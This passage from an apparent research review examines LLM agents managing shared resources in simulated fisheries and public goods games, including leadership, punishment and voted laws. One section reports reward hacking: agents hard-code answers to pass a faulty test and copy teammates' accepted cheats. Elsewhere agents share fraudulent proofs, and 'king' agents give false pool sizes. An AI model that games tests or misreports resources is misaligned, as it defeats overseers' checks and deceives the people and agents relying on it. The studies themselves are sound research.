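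Adding a second GPT-4o-mini agent made recovery much harder. The agents cannot talk until after the first catch. If both GPT-4o-mini agents take 20 tons in that catch and the other three agents take 10 each, the lake has only 60 tons in month 2, 40 fewer than at the start. A quota of 10 tons each then empties it in month 3. Two of the three groups with this mix collapsed, after three and four months, and the third survived.

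### Bosses and kings

In the experiments so far, the over-user has the same rights as everyone else. In a simulation called SovSim, Borah gives one agent more power and does not tell it to be selfish. SovSim follows a human experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker (2011), in which groups of four played a single round.

SovSim uses the doubling pool of $120 described earlier. A player that takes z dollars earns

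z/3 + R/4

where R is what remains after everyone has harvested. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The game lasts up to 12 rounds, and the agents know how many are left. They cannot talk to or penalise each other.

In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the boss game, three "workers" choose first, and the boss sees their harvests before taking up to $30 itself. In the king game, three "peasants" choose first, and the king can take everything they leave. In the fourth version, the king can also announce the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false.

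The table gives the number of runs out of five in which the pool survived, for the six models in Borah's main results. All four agents in a group use the same model.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
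| Average survival rate | 90% | 46.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Average drop from the equal game | – | 53.3% | 76.7% | 86.7% |

The last row averages each model's relative drop. Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the drops were 34.5%, 72.7% and 87.3%. The names "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain these results. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini's pools still collapsed in all five runs and GPT-4o's still survived in all five.

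Selfishness alone is a poor explanation for the worst kings. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and the king earns $20 in this round and can earn the same in every later one. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 once and nothing afterwards. Restraint is worthwhile for any discount factor of 0.2 or more, compared with 0.83 in GovSim's fishery. Over 12 rounds, a selfish king should hold back for eleven and take everything in the last.

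GPT-4o-mini's kings took nearly everything in the first round instead. In a separate test, the same model chose a sustainable harvest every time. In another, each of the six models chose a sustainable strategy over an immediate grab in at least 92% of questions. Ignorance of the rules is therefore a weaker explanation for the kings' behavior than for the failures in GovSim, where the models that failed the game also tended to fail the tests.

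The first round of the king game also shows why GPT-4o is an exception. The table compares it with the other models and with the 19 human groups that played this version. The largest sustainable harvest is $60. (Borah describes the figure for the peasants as the amount left in the pool, but a GPT-4o-mini king could not have taken $72.60 from the $15.20 listed. The figure must be what each peasant left of its $30 allowance, and the table uses it that way.)

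| Players | Three peasants take | King takes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $49.80 | $18.20 | $67.90 |
| GPT-4o | $36.00 | $17.40 | $53.40 |
| o3 | $59.40 | $12.60 | $72.00 |
| GPT-5 | $46.80 | $25.80 | $72.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $45.00 | $60.00 | $105.00 |
| o4-mini | $81.00 | $28.80 | $109.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $44.40 | $72.60 | $117.00 |

GPT-4o is the only one of the six models whose group stayed below $60. Its king took slightly more than an equal share, but its peasants offset this by taking less than theirs. In a surviving run that Borah plots, the king takes little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last, when no later rounds depend on the pool. Gemini-3.1-Flash, one of the other five models, also preserved the pool in every run of the king game.

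The human kings played only once, so taking everything would have earned them more money, but on average they took only about a quarter of what the peasants left. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini took three to four times as much as the humans, even though they had eleven more rounds at stake.

#### How much of the damage comes from the king

The leader extraction rate is the average share, over the rounds played, that the boss or king takes of what the subordinates leave. Borah finds that this rate has a correlation with survival time of −0.86 across the eleven models and −0.93 among the six models above. Borah concludes that the powerful agent's behaviour largely determines whether the pool survives.

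Part of this correlation is mechanical, because whatever the leader takes comes out of the stock. If the peasants leave $75, a king that takes more than 84% of it immediately ends the game under the rules.

Averaging over the rounds played strengthens the effect. A king that takes everything in round 1 has an extraction rate of 100%, while one that takes nothing for eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth has a rate of about 8%. Both empty the pool once, but the first king's game ends before any restrained rounds can lower its average.

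The measure can also count damage done by the peasants against the king. O4-mini's peasants took $81 in the first round, well over the sustainable $60, before the king had taken anything. The king then took most of the small remainder, which gave it a high extraction rate. With o3, the king took less than an equal share in the first round, while the peasants took nearly $20 each.

GPT-5's results also suggest that the outcome depends on the subordinates. In the boss game, its published figures fit a boss that takes $30 nearly every round and workers who take about $10 each, for a total of $60. The workers were compensating for a boss that took half of the harvest, and the pool survived every time. In the first round of the king game, GPT-5's king took less, about $26 on average, but its peasants took nearly $16 each. The group exceeded the threshold partly because the peasants, unlike the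 workers, did not hold back to compensate for their leader.

Payoff equality barely reflects how unfair the boss game was. GPT-5's score was 0.938, because every player also gets a quarter of what remains in the pool. A boss that takes $30 and leaves $60 earns $25 a round, and workers who take $10 each earn about $18. Equality in this group would be only 0.75 if it were measured by harvest alone.

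Despite these problems with the correlation, the comparison between games is good evidence that power matters, because the same model plays under different rules. The boss and king games give the cleanest comparison, since they differ mainly in that the king has no $30 limit. The average survival rate falls from 46.7% in the boss game to 23.3% in the king game. The equal and boss games differ in more ways, since the boss moves last and sees what the others took.

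In the version with announcements, the kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models understated the size of the pool. That could protect the pool by making the peasants take less, or it could leave more for the king to take. GPT-4o's kings gave a false figure in all 40 of their rounds. Their average extraction rate rose from 30% to 48%, which suggests that they took at least some of what the peasants left.

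### When a group can absorb an egoist

Whether the others can compensate for an egoist depends on the limit on individual harvests. In SovSim's boss game, the sustainable harvest is $60 and nobody can take more than $30. Even if the boss always takes the maximum, the three workers can keep the pool full by taking $10 each. GovSim has no such limit. A newcomer that asks for the whole lake gets all of it if the others ask for nothing, so their restraint cannot protect the fish. A group can always compensate for one egoist if the most it can take is no larger than the sustainability threshold, though the resulting division may be very unfair.

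If nothing limits the offender's harvest, the group depends on the offender changing its behaviour. GPT-4o-mini had probably misjudged the lake, and it accepted the correct figure after one conversation. The greedy newcomer could decide that fishing less would bring it more money in the long run. The agents in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiment were given new instructions every round to be uncooperative, so the others had little chance of persuading them. How often a group can reform a selfish member therefore depends heavily on how firmly the researchers fix that member's aims.

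Even a flexible agent has to hear an objection before it changes course, and the others can object only if they know what it has done. In GovSim, the complaints in the printed conversations respond to the mayor's report. None of these experiments hides the offender's harvest while keeping everything else the same, so they don't test how much visibility matters by itself. The nearest comparison is in SovSim, where false announcements hide the size of the pool. Among the six models, the pool survived in seven of 30 runs with an ordinary king and four of 30 with a king that made announcements, a difference too small to settle the question.

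The agents also have to talk early enough, because a single large catch before the first meeting can leave so few fish in the lake that the old quota is no longer safe. The group then has to agree on a lower temporary limit for everyone, even if it persuades the offender to accept an equal share. The GPT-4-turbo groups apparently failed to agree on one, while the DeepSeek groups succeeded.

A group has more trouble compensating for several selfish agents than for one, because the other members must cut their own use of the resource to make up for each. A larger group size can make this worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), results deteriorated faster as groups grew when most members used selfish strategies.

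## How selfish behaviour spreads through a population

Selfish behaviour can spread from one agent to others in three ways. Other agents may copy a selfish agent because it earns more than they do. They may copy it because nobody stops it, so overuse starts to look acceptable. Or they may prefer restraint but start overusing the resource in self-defence, because they expect the others to leave little behind. Knowing the reason helps predict how far the behaviour will spread. Agents that copy to earn more should stop once restrained agents earn more. Agents that copy what the group tolerates can continue even if they gain nothing, and defensive agents might return to restraint if they could trust the others again.

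### Ahead of one's own group, behind other groups

In the earlier fishery example, an agent that took 20 tons a month ended up with 48 tons, and its four restrained partners ended up with 28 each. Agents that look only at their own group see that the over-harvester caught the most. But each member of a group where everyone takes 10 tons a month gets 120 tons over the year, so agents that can also see that group have good reason to copy restraint. Selection between groups favours restraint here because members of the restrained group do well, even though selection within the mixed group favours the over-harvester, which does better than its partners.

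Huynh and colleagues prove a general version of this for their collective-risk game. Two players in the same group share the same pool and the same probability p of disaster if the group misses its target, so their expected payoffs differ only because of what they contributed. The player who contributed less comes out ahead by the difference in contributions if the group reaches its target, and by that difference times 1 − p if it fails. So even when the group fails, a free-rider has a higher expected payoff than the contributors in its group, unless disaster is certain.

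They then used the measured payoffs of their five models to simulate agents that switch to better-earning models. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected by imitation reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. When groups of six were drawn at random from a population of 30, imitation instead favoured Gemini, which contributes exactly its share, at moderate and high risk. A population of seven or eight was enough to shift the advantage from Qwen to Gemini. The winner also depended on which models were included and how strongly agents responded to payoffs, so these results don't give a general ranking of the models.

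A larger population helped cooperation in that simulation, but a larger group makes overuse more tempting, as in the fishery calculations. The common-pool game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao and colleagues, makes this easy to calculate. Each of n agents takes either 1/(2n) of the stock, which counts as restraint, or 1/n, which counts as overuse. If S′ is what remains and k is the capacity, the next stock is

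S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to a maximum of k.

If everyone holds back, half the stock remains and grows back to full, but nothing remains if everyone overuses it. The capacity is 4 units per agent, so each agent in a restrained group earns 2 units a round, or 40 over the 20 rounds.

The table applies these formulas to agents that never change their behaviour. It shows what one agent earns over 20 rounds, depending on how many others overuse the pool.

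| Group size | Others already overusing | Total if the agent holds back | Total if it overuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 46 |
| 4 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 64 | 0 | 40 | 79 |
| 64 | 15 | 25 | 46 |

An over-user always earns twice as much as a restrained agent in the same group. In a group of four, the first over-user gains only 15% compared with holding back, and a second agent that switches to overuse roughly halves its own total. If groups of four form at random, over-users out-earn restrained agents only when they make up at most about a sixth of the population or nearly all of it. In a group of 64, the first over-user almost doubles its total, and every later one also gains by switching, even once more than a third of the agents overuse the stock and it heads towards zero.

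### Strategies written in words, then in code

Willis and colleagues tested whether strategies written by language models follow the same pattern. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program, which played the game without consulting the model again. Each request asked for a collective or a selfish strategy, using one of four words for collective, such as "altruistic", or one of four for selfish, such as "opportunistic". The models wrote 9,216 programs for the common-pool game, a public goods game and a collective-risk game. Programs take little compute to run, so the researchers could test groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

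The instructions clearly affected how often the programs held back. Across every possible sequence of partners' moves in a short four-player common-pool game, GPT's collective programs held back 67% of the time and its selfish ones 15%. The figures were 51% and 28% for Claude, and 33% and 12% for Gemini. Oddly, when given the word "collective" itself in this game, all three models wrote programs closer to the selfish ones than to those for the other three collective words.

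The researchers measured each group's total reward as welfare efficiency, which is 0 for the lowest total the game allows and 100% for the highest. They then varied the share of selfish programs from none to all, with 200 random draws for each mix. More selfish programs generally meant lower welfare, but the models differed in how much selfishness their groups could absorb:

- In the common-pool game, Claude's and GPT's all-collective groups did well at every size. Their groups with a selfish majority did worse the larger they were.
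- Gemini's groups of four managed the pool well with any mix. In groups of 64, even its all-collective groups reached only 50%.
- In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's welfare collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's held up even in all-selfish groups.
- In the collective-risk game, only half the group needs to contribute. Welfare therefore peaked when about half the programs were collective, and larger collective majorities contributed more than necessary.

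#### What imitation does

To study imitation, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In every generation, each assistant plays four games in random groups. Its user then compares payoffs with one random other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ is the user's own payoff and πⱼ the other's, both scaled from 0 to 1. The number β sets how strongly payoffs matter and is 1 in the main experiment. If the payoffs are equal, the user copies half the time. With the widest possible gap, a user copies a better-earning setup 73% of the time and a worse one 27% of the time. A user who copies gets a different program written by that model with that attitude, not the successful program itself. Each generation also brings a 0.25% chance of a random change in the model, and the same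 for the attitude.

The simulation runs for 2,000 generations. The table averages the last 100 of them over 100 runs.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Random changes alone would leave about half the population collective. The collective attitude spread beyond that share only in the common-pool game with groups of four. Willis and colleagues attribute this to selection between groups. If half the population is collective, a collective agent in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance of having three collective partners, and fully collective groups earn a lot. In a group of 64, the chance that all the partners are collective is essentially zero.

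However, some of the 91% welfare in small groups came from selfish programs rather than altruism. Gemini's collective programs made up 43% of the final population and its selfish ones 41%. Its selfish programs are far more likely than the other models' to begin by cooperating, and they manage the pool well in groups of four. When the researchers raised β to 4, the collective share fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%, because most programs were then selfish but restrained enough to preserve the pool. In groups of 64, the same change cut the collective share to 6% and welfare to 8%.

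The luck of being in a good group also seems to matter less than an agent's effect on its own small group. When agents played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out that luck, welfare in the common-pool game hardly changed. It was 90% for groups of four and 14% for groups of 64.

The design leaves out most of what might restrain a selfish agent. Agents have only two options, so they can't cut back by exactly as much as an over-user takes. They know how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones, and they can't talk, so they can't single anyone out or agree on a quota. The programs can react during a game, but only in ways their code covers. To save money, Willis and colleagues had the models write the programs with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning could make the selfish programs either more patient or better at exploiting others. They present the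 results as a sign of risk, not a forecast of what real deployments would do.

Earlier evidence on imitation among language-model agents is harder to interpret. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a donor game, in which an agent can give up resources to bring another agent a larger benefit. The half of the agents that earned more survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that these trends might come from a bias in how the models write new strategies rather than from selection. Willis and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because their newcomers draw from a fixed set of programs and random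 changes favour neither attitude.

### Learning from others' results during the game

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, the agents themselves decide what to learn from each other. They fish from a lake, need a fixed amount of food each round and choose an effort between 0 and 1. The catch is proportional to effort and to the stock of fish, but nobody tells the agents this or explains how the stock regrows. They can see each other's effort and total payoff, revise their own strategy, punish each other, and vote on a community rule.

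Each agent started with a short motto, either an altruistic one such as "Share the lake's resources fairly with all villagers" or a selfish one such as "Take as much as you can before others do". Groups started all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. They fished in either a harsh lake, where fish regrew by at most 20% a round, or a rich one, where they regrew by at most 60%. Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds.

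Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with simple programs that copy the strategies of higher earners. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh lake. In the rich lake, mixed groups did best, which the researchers attribute to the wider range of strategies available to copy. Selfish groups also beat altruistic ones there, because the altruists were more likely to starve. This comparison may not isolate the effect of greed, because the selfish and altruistic programs also differ in how readily they punish. The paper describes the selfish programs as punishing less, but the published parameters give them a much higher chance of punishing.

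Language models followed this pattern only in part. In the harsh lake, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started altruistic, while smaller models ruined the lake early whatever their motto. Smaller models did better with a selfish start in the rich lake, where altruists sometimes starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, especially from a selfish start, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds from any start.

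A run ends when the first agent starves, so the study doesn't show what would happen next. If the run continued, the most restrained agents would probably starve first, and the survivors would be greedier on average even if no agent had copied another.

A selfish start did not determine a group's outcome. The mix of mottos accounted for only about 2% of the variation in survival time in either lake, though in the harsh lake its effect differed between models. The choice of model accounted for 28% in the rich lake. In one DeepSeek-R1 group, the first proposed rule was for everyone to fish at full effort, supposedly to keep the lake at its maximum, but by round 10 the group's policy was to reduce effort to 0.6.

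To find out what drove survival, the researchers tested three of the models without peer learning, without the vote, and without either. They report averages for the reduced versions and for all four versions together, so the average for the full version can be calculated.

| Average survival (rounds) | No voted rule | Voted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from peers | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Learning from peers | 17.6 | about 23.0 |

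On these averages, learning from peers helped slightly when there was no common rule and shortened survival when there was one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, especially in groups that start out selfish. An over-harvester looks successful until the stock runs down, so agents that judge by recent results may copy it before then. They don't report a direct test of the drop from 27.1 to 23.0, so chance could also explain it.

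### Copying what a group accepts

An agent may also copy a violation because it appears to be allowed. The best evidence for this comes from programming teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could pass that test only by breaking the instructions, for example by returning the expected answer for that particular input. Agents could instead stop and report the problem.

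Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Adding one accepted cheat to this record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An accepted cheat gives an agent both permission and a working method, and several experiments help separate the two:

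- Agents working alone with no cheat to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In a comparison group with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A hint of permission was therefore enough by itself.
- When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
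- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Those agents had little reason to think cheating was allowed, but they had seen code that passed the test.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, the final share was only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

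Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Norms in GovSim also persist through notes, but the same agents keep reading and rewriting those notes, so we can't infer from this result how long a bad norm would last there.

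Unlike agents in a fishery, the agents in Vaid's experiments share a record but no resource, so one agent's cheating takes nothing from the others and gives them no reason to retaliate or rush to take more themselves. The rule comes from their instructions, not from an agreement within the group. Cheating also takes some skill, which agents can pick up from a teammate's code, whereas any agent in a fishery already knows how to ask for more fish. Learning a method from others should therefore matter little in a commons. Apparent permission could still have an effect there, for instance if the mayor in GovSim reports a large catch and nobody objects, but Vaid's experiments don't test that.

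Reports on other teams of agents describe similar spread. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a shared library automatically stored fraudulent mathematical proofs that had passed the checker, and other agents found them there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading through a swarm of agents that shared a message board, but cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore be due to agents that were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

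A majority's influence on other agents doesn't necessarily weaken as the group gets larger. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that this influence stayed about the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, though those agents were choosing between opinions rather than deciding how much of a shared resource to harvest.

### Defecting in self-defence

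Defection in self-defence can spread selfish behaviour among agents that would all prefer to cooperate. An agent that can't tell who is overusing the resource can protect itself only by taking more, which also hurts the members who did nothing wrong and looks to them like another selfish act.

In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, a typical collective program from GPT cooperates if at least half the group did so in the previous round, and defects otherwise. Two of these programs in a group with two constant defectors keep cooperating, but if either defects once, both stop for good, because neither resumes cooperating alone. A typical collective program from Claude cooperates at random at least a quarter of the time, even when nobody else does, so a group of them can start cooperating again.

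Agents that consult a language model every round can also become trapped in defection. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of a model play games such as the prisoner's dilemma for up to 500 rounds, and varied how much of the history they could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw the last two rounds, but 21% when it saw the last 80. One defection provokes another, and with a long history the agents continue to see both for many rounds. When the researchers replaced the history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, cooperation largely recovered.

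Liu and colleagues link the decline more to a drop in agents' reasoning about the future than to growing suspicion, so the agents may be acting more out of impatience than fear.

The common-pool programs of Willis and colleagues appear to respond mainly to the remaining stock, not to how many others cooperated. A shrinking pool could lead programs to rush to take what is left, but it can also lead them to take less. Claude's selfish programs take heavily at first and less in later rounds, when the stock is probably running low.

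## Rules, punishment, leaders and training as remedies

Selfish behaviour spreads when it pays and nobody stops it, so a group can fight it by making overuse unprofitable or impossible. Many human communities do both. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. She found eight features that the lasting ones tended to have:

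1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users who put more work in get more out.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors check the resource and the users' behaviour, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so a first offence brings a small penalty and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
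6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large resources have several layers of organisation, with small groups nested inside larger ones.

The basic GovSim game provides the first of these and a monitor, the mayor, but no sanctions.

Graduated sanctions make sense when some offenders are confused and others are selfish. An agent that took 20 tons by mistake may cut back once it is told the correct figure, in which case a heavy fine would add nothing. A selfish agent stops only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain. If it takes 30 tons a month while the others take less to compensate, it gains 20 tons over an equal share, so the fine has to be at least 20 tons a month. If the group detects only half of its offences, the fine has to be at least 40 tons.

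### Punishment and who pays for it

The best-known experiment on punishment is Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). People in groups of four played a public goods game, and in some versions they could pay to reduce another member's earnings. Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment but stayed much higher with it, and they came close to the maximum when the same four people stayed together. People punished free-riders even when the groups changed every round, so that they had little chance of benefiting if a free-rider later contributed more.

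That willingness matters because punishers have to give something up, and each member would rather someone else did. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another public goods game to test whether language models would punish anyway. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how much to contribute. The software multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally among the group's members.

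Members of one group can then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments, while the other group has neither option. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes 3 away. Agents cannot talk, and the software relabels them every round, so they cannot build reputations.

Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions, and one of them is an egoist that contributes nothing. A contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, so the egoist gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. Six punishments take away 18 tokens, enough to cancel that gain. If the egoist then contributes everything in later rounds, each of the other members earns 4.6 tokens more per round. A member that pays for all six punishments therefore recovers what it spent in two rounds. But a member that leaves the punishing to others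 gets the same 4.6 tokens without spending any, and if every member does this, nobody punishes, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

The table shows the main results. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people had the same choice between groups. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
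|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
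| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. The two o1 models did free-ride heavily, but o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort mostly contributed a fixed, middling amount.

The results from the cooperative models are weak evidence that punishment works. These models had no free-riders to punish, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. Their groups may have cooperated because members could be punished, or because the models tend to contribute anyway.

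Punishment can also cost more than it brings in. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round, but they ended up with 37. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

In the later *CoopEval* study, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models almost always defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. This suggests that reasoning is not what separates models that cooperate from those that defect. However, Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, while the prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* set no goal.

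Other studies found little evidence that agents will police each other well. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated a human punishment experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The option to punish did not increase cooperation, and some agents punished contributors. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for the software or an overseer to impose. No group proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, although an automated search for good rules produced such a rule.

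Leaving punishment to an authority avoids the second-order problem only if the authority punishes well. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) gave one member of each group the power to fine the others. A single persistent free-rider still lowered the group's earnings in nearly every condition.

### Elected, appointed and absent leaders

A leader can also help without punishing anyone, by proposing a limit and reminding the group of it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of GovSim with eight agents and six rounds. The remaining fish multiply each round by a random factor between 1 and 3. At the average factor of 2, a full lake can sustain a catch of 6.25 units per agent.

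Would-be leaders had one of four attitudes. Altruists put the group's reward first even at their own expense, prosocial agents aimed for a high group reward, individualists pursued their own reward, and competitive agents also wanted the others to get less. The individualist is the closest to a pure egoist, since the competitive agent is partly spiteful.

In groups with elections, four candidates each write a policy before the harvest and the other four agents vote. In groups with an appointed leader, the same agent writes the policy every round. The leader reports on the catches and opens the discussion, but nobody has to follow its policy. Leaderless groups consist entirely of agents with neutral instructions.

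Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups that elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and caught 55.4% more. They lasted 35.5% longer than groups with appointed leaders and caught 16.7% more. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when instructed to be honest, with ten runs per row.

| Leadership | Runs that lasted six rounds | Average rounds | Total catch | Equality |
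|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed, prosocial | 90% | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 80% | 5.2 | 182 | 0.90 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 40% | 3.2 | 165 | 0.76 |
| Appointed, competitive | 0% | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |
| Elected from one altruist, two prosocial agents and one individualist | 90% | 5.6 | 186 | 0.91 |
| Elected from one of each attitude | 50% | 3.9 | 179 | 0.75 |
| Elected from one prosocial agent, two individualists and one competitive agent | 50% | 3.9 | 171 | 0.72 |
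| No leader | 0% | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |

Groups with a prosocial appointed leader did better than groups with elected leaders did on average. Elections did better than appointments overall because the average for appointments includes individualistic and competitive leaders, whose groups did badly. Elections are therefore useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which leader is good. Voters chose well, and competitive candidates often got no votes when all four attitudes were available.

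The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret. A leader publishes a policy before the first harvest, whereas a leaderless group has nothing to discuss until afterwards. All ten leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first round, the same early failure as in the original GovSim experiments. Any plan might have helped them, even one that didn't come from a leader. The groups with elections also contain more altruistic and prosocial members, who would probably fish less even without an election.

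A competitive agent can keep overfishing even when it loses elections. When one replaced one of the two prosocial candidates, the survival rate fell from 90% to 50%, though with ten runs per condition, a gap this large would appear by chance about 14% of the time. The groups seldom elected the competitive agent, but it still took an average of 11.5 units a round, nearly twice the sustainable share.

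In the groups of 20 agents, where the sustainable share is 2.5 units, the competitive agent took 6.6, but the lake still lasted in nine of ten runs because the other candidates took less. The altruist took only 0.3 units, and equality was 0.61. The group therefore compensated for the competitive agent's overuse without changing that agent's behaviour.

Leaders can make matters worse, as Borah's kings did, when they have the power to take more than the others. Faulkner and colleagues' leaders have little power of this kind, which also means they can't force an egoist to follow a policy.

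### Laws that the agents write and vote on

Rehm's experiment, described earlier for its harsher lake, lets agents make binding rules. After the harvest and a discussion, an agent can propose a law as a short computer program. The software tests the law on a copy of the game, and the agents vote after reading a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the group repeals or changes it. A law can cap catches, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member.

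By default, an agent that exceeds its cap loses the whole excess. No member has to spend resources or volunteer to enforce the rule, so the second-order problem disappears.

Rehm ran eight models with and without law-making in three versions of the fishery, five times per combination. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without any member starving rose from 52.5% without law-making to 75.0% with it. The overall benefit is uncertain because the p-value of .035 rises to .211 after correction for the study's six comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most. Its groups failed in all five runs without laws, after 2.6 rounds on average, but succeeded in four of five with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, succeeding in one run instead of three.

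Law-making did not reliably help when food was scarce. In the middle version, 5% of groups succeeded with or without it. In the harshest version, success rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Without savings to share out, a group in that version has to shrink or let members starve. The agents proposed many laws that would have removed a member, but they voted against those laws.

| Type of law | Share of proposals, all versions | Share of these that passed |
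|---|---|---|
| Cap on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the member named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

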